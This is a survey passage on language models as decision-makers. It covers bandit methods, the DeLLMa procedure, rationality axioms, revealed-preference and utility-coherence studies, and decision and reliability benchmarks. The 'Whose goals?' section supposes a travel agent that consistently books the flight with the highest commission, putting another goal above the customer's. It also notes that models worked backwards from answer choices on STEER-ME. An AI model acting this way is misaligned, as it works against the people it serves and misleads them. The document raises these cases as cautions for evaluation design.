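Standard bandit algorithms struggle when there are too many options to try. UCB, for example, tries every option at least once, which is infeasible if the options are all possible titles for a paper. A language model can generate a few sensible candidates, and the algorithm can then find the best of them.

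Harris and Slivkins tested this with 1,682 films and the ratings of 943 users. A small model saw the list of films and picked 10 or 19 for a user whose taste it didn't know. UCB then recommended from that shortlist for 1,000 rounds. Here are the average total rewards, where 1,000 is the most anyone could earn:

| Source of the shortlist | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
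| Qwen2.5-7B | 672 | 678 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

A longer list is more likely to contain a film the user loves, but UCB spends more rounds trying the other films. Mistral did better with the shorter list. The comparison does not include a shortlist of the films with the highest average ratings, which would have needed no language model and might have done well.

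In another test, GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and suggested titles, which scored higher the closer they were in meaning to the real one. For papers on general relativity, five suggestions scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.40 for titles that a search method picked from other papers. But a single suggestion scored 0.63, so most of the benefit came from one good guess, and having several titles to explore added only a little.

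### Posterior sampling in words

Instead of leaving the algorithm to code, a designer can have language models carry out its steps. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with *posterior sampling*, which extends Thompson sampling from bandits to tasks with several steps. Their agent uses three separately prompted models. In a version of the word game Wordle, where the agent has to find a hidden five-letter word with no repeated letters, it works like this:

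1. The designer writes down the starting beliefs, for example that all suitable English words are equally likely.
2. One model reads the beliefs and names a single word that fits them, such as "crane".
3. Another model plays as if "crane" were the answer, entering one letter at a time. The game reports whether each letter is in the right place, in the wrong place or absent.
4. A third model reads the record and rewrites the beliefs: R is second, A is in the word but not third, and C, N and E are absent.
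5. The process returns to step 2, where the first model might now name "broad".

The agent explores because it commits to one plausible guess at a time and learns from the result, and it stops exploring once only one guess is left. None of the prompts include an instruction to explore. With $N$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the method needs $N(H+2)$ calls. Five attempts at a five-letter word take 35 calls, which cost about 11 cents with GPT-4o.

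In Wordle and in a game with a three-digit combination lock, this agent found the answer with less regret than Reflexion and two other language-model agents. Arumugam and Griffiths also ran the best of those three on Wordle with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It still did not significantly beat posterior sampling with GPT-4o, so in this case the agent's structure made up for a weaker model.

The method also worked on the hard five-button task, where the starting beliefs, stated in words, were a beta(1, 1) distribution for each button. The sampling step was the weak point. At a temperature of 1 or below, the model tended to produce samples that favoured whichever button had given rewards most often, so the agent was often greedy. At 1.2, the agent's regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling, though the comparison rests on only 20 runs. In earlier experiments,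 changing the temperature did little to improve exploration. It can do more here because it varies the agent's guess about the world, and the agent then acts consistently on that guess.

Long-term planning under uncertainty was a bigger problem. In RiverSwim, the agent can collect a reward of 0.005 downstream or swim upstream, where each attempt succeeds 35% of the time, to reach a reward of 1. With three positions in the river, GPT-4o mostly failed, while o1-mini did as well as the conventional algorithm. With four positions, o1-mini failed too. It kept assigning some probability to impossible moves in its written beliefs, and the acting model often chose badly even when its guess about the river was nearly right. GPT-4o had occasionally left a move out of its updates, which makes the agent fail if that move leads to the reward. Code that stores counts in a table makes none of these mistakes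 and, for a problem this easy to write as a table, is much cheaper than o1-mini, which cost $7.50 per run.

### Predicting rewards and taking turns

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, kept the algorithm in code and used the model only to predict rewards. In one version, the model predicts every option's reward at a temperature that falls over time, and the code picks the highest prediction. In the other, the temperature is 0 and the code adds the exploration. If $j$ is the option with the highest predicted reward $\hat r_j$, the code picks each other option $i$ with probability

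$$p_i = \frac{1}{c + \gamma(\hat r_j - \hat r_i)}$$

and option $j$ the rest of the time. With $c = 3$, $\gamma = 10$ and predictions of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the probabilities are 67.5%, 20% and 12.5%. An option that looks only slightly worse gets more tries than one that looks much worse.

With 16 options, each described by four numbers, both versions had lower regret than GPT-3.5 choosing directly. The version with falling temperature did better on average, and the other was more consistent. On text tasks, the result depended on whether the options had meaningful names. Direct choice did about as well as reward prediction when the model had to match a passage to a named concept. Reward prediction did far better, with both GPT-3.5 and the newer DeepSeek-V3, when the options were numerical codes for product categories. However, the method requires a lot of computation because 16 options take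 16 predictions every round.

*Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) used far fewer model calls by combining a model with a bandit algorithm. In each round, the harness randomly picks one of them to choose, and it raises the probability of picking whichever has been earning more. The algorithm learns from every round, including those in which the model chose. On a task with 13,330 product categories and nearly 1.2 million rounds, the model chose in only 1.5% of rounds. The combination was right 33.6% of the time, while neither alone exceeded 5.5%.

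The model was Flan-T5 small, a long-outdated model with only 80 million parameters. It helped because its early choices were right often enough to give the algorithm useful examples. On a smaller task with 311 options, the larger Flan-T5 alone scored 0.124, the algorithm alone 0.118, and the two together 0.179 with 89,449 calls to the model. Capping the calls at 10,000 still gave 0.168, about four-fifths of the gain for a ninth of the calls. But an algorithm that learned only from the model's choices scored 0.067, worse than one that learned without any help, because it also needed results from options the model would not have chosen.

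### When is a language model needed at all?

An algorithm need not call a language model in every round just because its input includes text. An *embedding* model, which costs much less to run, can turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a conventional bandit algorithm can learn from those numbers. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches on simulated film recommendations with six kinds of reward. LinUCB is a version of UCB that predicts reward as a weighted sum of the context features. The reward-prediction method asks a language model several times what reward each option will give, then picks the option with the highest average plus a bonus for how much the answers vary. The table shows regret, so lower is better.

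| What determines the reward | LinUCB | Model chooses | Model predicts all rewards together | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from the text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| A language model's judgement | 43.2 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 130.4 |
| Numbers, by a linear rule | 36.6 | 190.0 | 65.7 | 256.2 |
| Numbers, by a polynomial | 351.9 | 302.7 | 374.2 | 568.2 |
| Numbers, by a piecewise rule | 181.6 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 297.2 |
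| Numbers, by sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 43.7 | 103.7 | 297.5 |

Berdica and colleagues derive a two-step test from these results and others on sorting customer messages. The designer first asks whether judging a reward requires understanding the text. If it does, a language model is probably worth using. If the reward depends only on numbers or structure, a conventional algorithm should be enough. When the answer is unclear, the designer runs LinUCB on embeddings of different lengths. Longer embeddings let it reach a higher final accuracy but take more rounds to learn from. If its accuracy levels off near the language model's with short or medium embeddings, the language model isn't worth its cost.

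This order is sensible, but the evidence for the first step is mixed. On the polynomial, a designer following the test would use a conventional algorithm, but direct choice had the lowest regret in the table. With only five runs, that lead could be chance. The second step also requires comparing against the language model's accuracy, so the designer has to run the model on at least a sample. Both models in the study were small models from 2024, so a stronger model might justify its cost more often.

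If a model is wrong about an option but gives the same answer every time, the bonus for varying answers is zero and does not push the algorithm to test that option.

### Expected utility with DeLLMa

Many important decisions happen only once, so a bandit algorithm has nothing to learn from. For these, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, follow the textbook procedure of decision theory. Suppose a farmer wants to know which fruit to plant for the highest revenue:

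1. *List the states.* The model names unknown factors that matter, such as drought or the price of pears, and a few possible values for each. Ten factors with three values each make $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states.
2. *Estimate probabilities.* The model rates every value on a scale of six phrases from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the phrases into numbers and rescales them to add up to 1 for each factor.
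3. *Elicit utilities.* Code draws a sample of states and pairs each with every fruit. The model ranks these combinations in small batches by how well they serve the farmer's goal, and code turns the rankings into a score for each combination.
4. *Maximise expected utility.* Code averages the scores for each fruit and picks the highest.

This is the rule for rational choice given earlier, with the model supplying both the probabilities and the utilities.

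For example, option A might pay 10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, while option B pays 4 for certain. If utility equals money, A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the procedure picks A. If the probability were 0.35, A would be worth 3.5 and the procedure would pick B. The choice changes at a probability of 0.4. A user who can see this calculation knows which number to question, whereas a model asked directly might answer only "A".

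The utilities matter as much. A farmer who would be ruined by earning nothing might value money by its square root. Even at a probability of 0.5, A is then worth only 1.58 and B is worth 2, so B is the better choice.

Rankings can lose this kind of information. They show that 10 is better than 4 and 4 better than 0, but not by how much. If the scores come out evenly spaced at 2, 1 and 0, the procedure switches from B to A at a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4. At 0.45 it would pick B, although A is worth 4.5 and B only 4.

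Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 choices between fruits and 120 between stocks. With GPT-4, it picked the option that turned out best in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, answering directly at a similar cost, did so in 33.3% and 35.0%, close to the 30% expected from random guessing.

The 240 problems are weaker evidence than 240 independent problems would be. Each set of 120 contains every combination of two or more of the same seven options, and the outcomes come from a single year for fruits and a single month for stocks. A method that happens to favour the option that did best is therefore right in all 63 problems that include that option. The scoring also counts a good bet that loses as a mistake, because it treats whichever option turned out best as the right choice.

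The probabilities contributed little. In a cheaper version of the fruit test, GPT-4 was right 60.0% of the time with its own probabilities and 58.3% when every value was treated as equally likely, a difference of two problems. Much of the gain probably came from making the model compare outcomes one scenario at a time. Newer models may need less help with the final calculation, since GPT-5.6 Terra already turned its beliefs into sensible decisions in tests by Smolin and Wilder.

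### What gets lost

Simplifying a decision so that an algorithm can handle it means leaving things out. DeLLMa, for example, treats the unknown factors as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose an option pays 10 only if there is a drought *and* prices are high, each with probability 0.5, and the two always occur together. The option's expected value is 5. Under independence, the probability of both is 0.25, so the procedure calculates a value of 2.5 and selects a guaranteed payoff of 4 instead.

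An algorithm's rule for exploring can also exclude useful actions. Posterior sampling only makes guesses that could be the answer. In the Wordle example, "broad" tests only three new letters, because R and A are already known. The rules also allowed strings that aren't words, so the agent could have tested five new letters at once. Posterior sampling would never choose such a string, however informative, because it can't be the answer.

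The most damaging omission is leaving the correct answer off the list of possibilities. Arumugam and Griffiths also had their agent diagnose customers' technical problems, starting from a list of possible causes that GPT-4o had written. The list sometimes lacked the true cause, which then had a starting probability of zero that no evidence could raise. With the original lists, the agent did about as well as the other language-model agents. It did far better when the researchers ensured that every list included the true cause, but a real help desk can't do that.

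Designers can at least reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose three listed causes have 30% each and the remaining 10% is for anything else. After the agent rules out two causes, the probability that the cause isn't on the list rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. If the fix for the third cause fails too, the harness can stop the algorithm and ask the model for a new list.

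## How can one test whether an agent's choices are rational?

"Rational" can mean that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, that they come close to the best possible result, or that they resemble a sensible person's. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. An agent that always takes the $5 is consistent, and many cautious people would do the same, but it earns half as much as the gamble would pay on average. An agent that takes whichever option the prompt lists first is inconsistent, but if the order varies at random, it earns $7.50 on average, more than the consistent agent.

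An experimenter has to know the best possible result to calculate an agent's regret, but not to test its consistency, which only requires comparing the agent's choices with each other.

### The axioms of rational choice

Decision theorists define consistency by a short list of rules, or *axioms*:

- *Dominance*: never choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none.
- *Completeness*: for any two options, prefer one or be indifferent, whatever order they come in.
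- *Transitivity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles should not reverse your choice between them.

Breaking transitivity can cost an agent money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It then owns what it started with and is $3 poorer. Economists call this a *money pump*.

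People often break independence. Many prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. If $u$ is the value of each prize and getting nothing has value 0, the first choice requires $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$ and the second requires the reverse inequality.

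In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Expected utility is therefore a standard of consistency as well as a decision procedure, and an agent can meet the standard without calculating expected utilities.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested these four axioms on several model families. To test completeness, they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options the second time. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and checked whether the model switched only once. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms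 more often than those that did not, across families and sizes.

Some of the questions were easy, though. One independence question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first gamble dominates the second, so the model only had to notice that 30 is more than 20. The prompt also told it to maximise its monetary gain. Passing such a question is evidence that a model can pursue a goal it is given, but not that it has stable preferences of its own.

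An agent's probabilities can also be checked against axioms. Suppose an agent gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and will bet at those odds. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, so it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes scoring agents by their largest guaranteed loss of this kind, which a program can calculate without knowing the weather.

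An agent's probability estimates may pass one test of rationality and fail another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But when increasing some cause should have steadily raised or lowered its estimates, they moved the wrong way 29% of the time.

### Revealed preference

Economists can also infer preferences from purchases. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods and shops twice:

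| Prices | Agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 |

On the first trip, the agent could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more of either good. It bought (2, 4) instead, so it must like (2, 4) better. Its choice on the second trip implies the reverse. If the agent always prefers more of a good to less, no stable preference fits both choices.

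The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, also covers longer chains of purchases. When an agent buys a bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, it reveals that it likes $x_t$ at least as much as any bundle $x_s$ it could have afforded, meaning any with $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. GARP requires that if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, then $x_t$ must not have been cheaper than $x_s$ when the agent bought $x_s$. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them all.

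Economists measure how serious a violation is with the *cost-efficiency index*. They count a bundle as affordable only if it costs less than a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent, and find the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, that value is 0.8, which suggests that the agent may have wasted up to 20% of its money.

An agent can violate GARP without making a mistake. Both times, this agent bought more of the pricier good. If it treats a high price as a sign of quality, its behaviour makes sense, but its preferences then depend on prices, and GARP assumes they don't.

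Passing the test may also be weak evidence of rationality. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), GPT-3.5 made 25 budget choices in each of four areas, including food and risky assets. According to Andrews, its average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of human participants. But an agent that always spends half its money on each good, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score of 1. At the prices above, it would buy (5, 2.5) and then (2.5, 5). Each bundle would have cost 12.5 at the other's prices, which is over budget, so the two choices don't conflict. A model could pass by following this rule without considering what the goods are for.

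Few tests of this kind have been run on newer models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that existing results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a professional role, such as economist, substantially reduced its consistency. He knows of no revealed-preference test of whether a language model's investments fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

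### Do models have coherent utilities?

Researchers also test preferences over things that have no price, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. They have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes and then fit a utility to each outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a model in which the utility of outcome $i$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is then

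$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models had fewer intransitive choices and fitted this formula better, and the paper concluded that language models develop coherent values.

Critics object that the question format may create these preferences, because the models had to pick one of two outcomes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers with and without a neutral option and found that a ranking of countries emerged when the model had to state a preference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depends. When asked directly for their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

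An indifferent agent can still choose consistently. If it always picks whichever country comes first in the alphabet, its choices are transitive and a utility function fits them perfectly. But a neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, since training may have taught a model to avoid taking sides. In a transcript printed by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B chose $30 over $20, but only after writing at length about whether it should call itself indifferent because an AI can't receive money.

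A harder test is whether preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. It should choose better versions at least as often as worse ones. On average across 16 models and settings, this held across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, although the models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they saw them side by side.

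This is a strict standard. If each of the six steps up has a 92% chance of going the right way, all six will do so only about 60% of the time. The test also favours models that don't respond to the improvements, because choices that stay the same never move the wrong way. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but on average its choices hardly changed from one version to the next. It also had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend, 58%.

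Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than model size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes by 17 to 33 points, and the middle size beat the largest. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that models' choices were only partly consistent. A single ranking of moral principles fitted five models' choices in 36 of 60 sets of questions. For GPT-5.2, it fitted 10 of 12 sets. Whether a ranking fitted depended on how serious the situations were and on the order of the options.

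Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, not distinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since texts written under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

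The models may not have believed the promise, or they may do equally good work for any cause, as most users would want. Either way, a designer can't assume that preferences measured with paired questions will predict what an agent does in its job.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

Other tests mark each choice right or wrong. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides rational decision-making into 64 skills, from adding numbers to finding the best strategy against an opponent, and provides multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. Users decide which skills count, and can reward a model for sharing human biases. The results also show whether a model that does well on an advanced skill fails at the simpler skills that skill requires. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models tested, but it did no better than guessing on questions about responding to an opponent's move.

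STEER assumes that utility is linear in money so that each question has one right answer, which means it would mark the cautious agent that takes $5 as wrong. Raman and colleagues say they chose this assumption as an easily understood reference point, not because it is right in every circumstance.

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on markets, tested 27 models. The reasoning model o1-preview scored highest on every skill. But models often worked backwards from the answer choices, which an agent can't do without a list that includes the right answer.

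Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used all three standards in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with tests from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour, and compared the scores with published human results. Some of the tests have correct answers, but others are questionnaires on which a model rates its own thinking style. A high self-rating is weak evidence of how the model decides.

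The scores for games show how combining standards in one benchmark can cause problems. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 40 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player 12. In a single round, defecting always gives a player the higher payoff, so the game theory section counts defection as rational. The section on group behaviour uses an endless version of the game and counts high joint payoffs as rational, which favours cooperation. Both rules are reasonable for the games they score. When the game repeats with these payoffs, two players can sustain cooperation if each expects at least a 40% chance of another round and punishes any defection by defecting from then on.

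Most models scored lower than people on game theory and higher on cooperation. Zhou and colleagues infer that strategic games are too complex for most models, but a habit of cooperating in every game would also produce both results. A user who wants a negotiating agent needs to know which explanation is right, but can't determine that from these scores.

The study tested reasoning models only on cognitive science questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77 overall, against 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75, slightly below the 0.79 of the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. To check whether models had memorised the questions, the researchers changed some names and numbers, and most scores barely changed. This rules out memorised answers, but the models could still have memorised how to solve each type of puzzle. For example, if lily pads double every day and cover a lake on day 48, they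 cover half of it on day 47, and a model that knows this puzzle can easily solve a version with 24 days.

### Priced actions and a changing budget

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested whether agents spend sensibly. Their 304 tasks are mostly questions to research, and every action has a price. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, deep research 260 and asking a person 520. Some answers turn up in a cheap search, some need deep research or a more expensive model, and some questions rest on a false premise, so the agent should stop. If $C$ is the total cost, the utility of a run is

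$$U = \begin{cases} R - \lambda C & \text{if the answer is right and within budget,}\\ -\lambda C & \text{if it is wrong and within budget,}\\ -\infty & \text{if the agent exceeds the budget.}\end{cases}$$

With $R = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$, a deep search that fits within the budget is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 26 percentage points.

Seven agents took part, along with simple scripts for comparison. The benchmark divides the tasks into a group of 222 that includes all those needing expensive actions and a group of 82 where the agent should save money. The final score is the lower of the two success rates. These are the results for two scripts and for the three agents that used the priced tools:

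| Agent | "Spend" group | "Save" group | All tasks | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always buys deep research | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% |
| Script that tries cheap actions first | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The script that always buys deep research never considers whether it needs to, yet it succeeds on 76.3% of all tasks because most of them are in the "spend" group. Scoring an agent by its weaker side means that it can't do well by always spending or always saving. (The scripts can read the correct answer once they reach it, so their scores are not comparable with the models'.)

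The lower rate can still miss waste within a group. A cheap model is good enough in 53 of the 222 "spend" tasks, but any run within the budget counts as successful, so the script still gets 100% there.

The other four agents worked in coding environments and scored between 44.6% and 53.6%, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring highest. They saw different prices, and Wu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct which priced actions they took, so the researchers draw no conclusions about how economically these agents behaved.

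An agent can stay within a budget without taking it into account. To test for this, the researchers varied the budget on 115 tasks that needed deep research, which cost about 322 units including the steps around it. A rational agent should start using deep research once the budget exceeds that amount. GPT-5.4 used it on none of the tasks at a budget of 202, one at 370 and three at 644. Gemini made the opposite mistake on 72 tasks that a cheap search could answer. It used deep research on 19.4% of them at the largest budget, up from 1.4%.

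These results come from one main prompt and one run per task and budget, so they describe only the configurations tested. Telling the agents more clearly when to spend might help, as it did for the shopping agents that had to pay for product details.

### Judging a decision apart from its outcome

An agent can get the right answer within budget and still have made a bad decision. Suppose one tool works 80% of the time and another, at the same price, works 60% of the time. Choosing the first is the better decision, even though it will fail in about one run out of five and the second will succeed in about three out of five. It takes about 80 runs with each tool to detect the difference reliably from outcomes alone, but someone who knows the success rates can tell from a single choice whether the agent decided well. The DeLLMa tests of fruit and stock choices had this problem of judging decisions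 by their outcomes.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that a list of correct choices would be a better standard but is often impractical to produce. It also points out that a decision can be sound given what the agent knew and still score badly when judged by outcomes that depended on information the agent lacked.

People who judge decisions by their results show *outcome bias*, and agents that write lessons for themselves may show it too. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this in 256 artificial worlds, each with two tools of known reliability. A script chose the better or the worse tool, and the experimenters assigned success or failure. A model then wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing the lesson cut choices of the worse tool to 7.5% after an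 unlucky failure. A harness that stores reviews could easily include a similar note.

One can also grade each decision in a long project separately. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 cases for *Decision-Centric Research*, each of which describes the state of a scientific project and asks one question, such as whether to continue or which experiment to run next. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the expected answer in 36.4% of the test cases, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on similar cases, gave it in 89.4%.

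The researchers wrote the rules that determined the expected answers, so the small model may mainly have learned those rules. In an earlier version of the benchmark, another model answered independently and agreed with the rules in only 15 of 60 cases. DeepSeek's low score may therefore reflect disagreement with the rules more than poor judgement. The value of such an answer key depends on the reasons behind its answers, which experienced scientists would need to check.

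### Whose goals?

An agent that acts for someone else should make choices that are good by that person's goals, but consistency tests check only whether *some* goal fits its choices. A travel agent that always books the flight with the highest commission would pass tests of dominance, transitivity and revealed preference if the tester treats commission as its goal. Andrews similarly warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. A consistent agent with the wrong goal can be worse for the customer than an inconsistent one, because its errors all favor that goal.

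A designer can test whether an agent's choices serve the user by writing down the user's goal and measuring how much value the agent loses. Suppose a traveller values an hour at $20 and can choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a three-hour flight for $260. Including the traveller's time, the slower flight costs $300 and the faster one $320, so an agent that always picks the fastest flight loses $20. If the slower flight took eight hours, it would cost $360 in total, and the same agent would be right, though its choices would be no more consistent than before.

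Users seldom state their goals as numbers, so the agent has to estimate the numbers from a description, and those estimates also need to be tested for consistency. If a model judges that a customer would pay $120 for one hotel room and $90 for another, it should also judge that $30 would compensate the customer for getting the second room instead of the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind to test whether one stable utility in dollars can reproduce a model's judgements, and finds that it cannot.

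Sometimes the goals themselves are inconsistent. Suppose three friends ask an agent to plan a holiday. The first prefers the beach, then the city, then the mountains; the second prefers the city, then the mountains, then the beach; and the third prefers the mountains, then the beach, then the city. Two of the three prefer the beach to the city, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the beach. An agent that followed the majority on each pair would fail the transitivity test because of the voting rule, not because of an error in its reasoning.

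## How can one test whether an agent's choices are reliable?

An agent that chooses consistently in one test may choose differently in another. It is *reliable* if its choice is sound and stays the same when someone runs it again, rewords the request without changing its meaning, gives it a longer task, or changes a condition that shouldn't matter, such as the date format in a database. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that fails a task every time is also consistent.

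### Repeated success

If an agent handles 90% of customer requests correctly and its errors are independent, it has only about a 43% chance of handling eight in a row correctly ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$).

Errors are often not independent. Compare an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of request with one that always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. But if each agent receives one randomly chosen request eight times, the first gets all eight right 43% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ of $m$, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds $k$ times running is

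$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{\,k},$$

which is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power $k$.

The two agents also need different remedies. Taking the majority answer of three tries raises the first agent's accuracy from 90% to about 97% on yes-or-no decisions. It doesn't help the second agent, which needs another model, a tool or a person to handle the tenth kind of request.

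Researchers use two measures of repeated tries. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ recorded tries, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds (*pass@k*) and the chance that all $k$ succeed (*pass^k*) are estimated by

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in five of six tries and $k = 4$, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is 100%, while the estimated chance that all $k$ succeed is 33%. The first measure suits a coding agent whose attempts a test can check before anyone uses them. The second suits an agent that issues refunds, where every attempt takes effect.

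Average reward can hide failure in the same way. An agent that earns 50 in every run has the same average as one that earns 60 in five runs out of six and nothing in the sixth.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated success on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model has to be right in four tries at each of the four questions, or 16 answers in all. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this measure.

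| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If their errors had been independent, the top five would have scored about 60%, so their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops between one try and four, so it gets nearly all of its failed questions wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna's score drops 14 points, so it answers many of its failed questions correctly on some tries.

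However, models that got one question wrong usually got similar questions right. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the question families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. A test that included one randomly chosen question from such a family would miss the weakness three times out of four.

More reasoning helped some models a great deal. It raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strictest measure from 35.3% to 67.6%, but made no clear difference to Gemini 4 Neon's.

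These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People also made mistakes. On one question from each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers removed the questions people found hardest. The exam doesn't involve tools or sequences of actions, so it can't test whether an agent would notice an error and recover from it.

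### Changed conditions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents that take actions, on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The newest models were from mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times, then tried it again with five rewordings, with a 20% chance of tool failures, and with changes such as renamed data fields.

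Reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They coped well with tool failures, yet some did noticeably worse after a harmless rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but even this didn't make results identical between runs, partly because of rounding differences in the computers that run the models.

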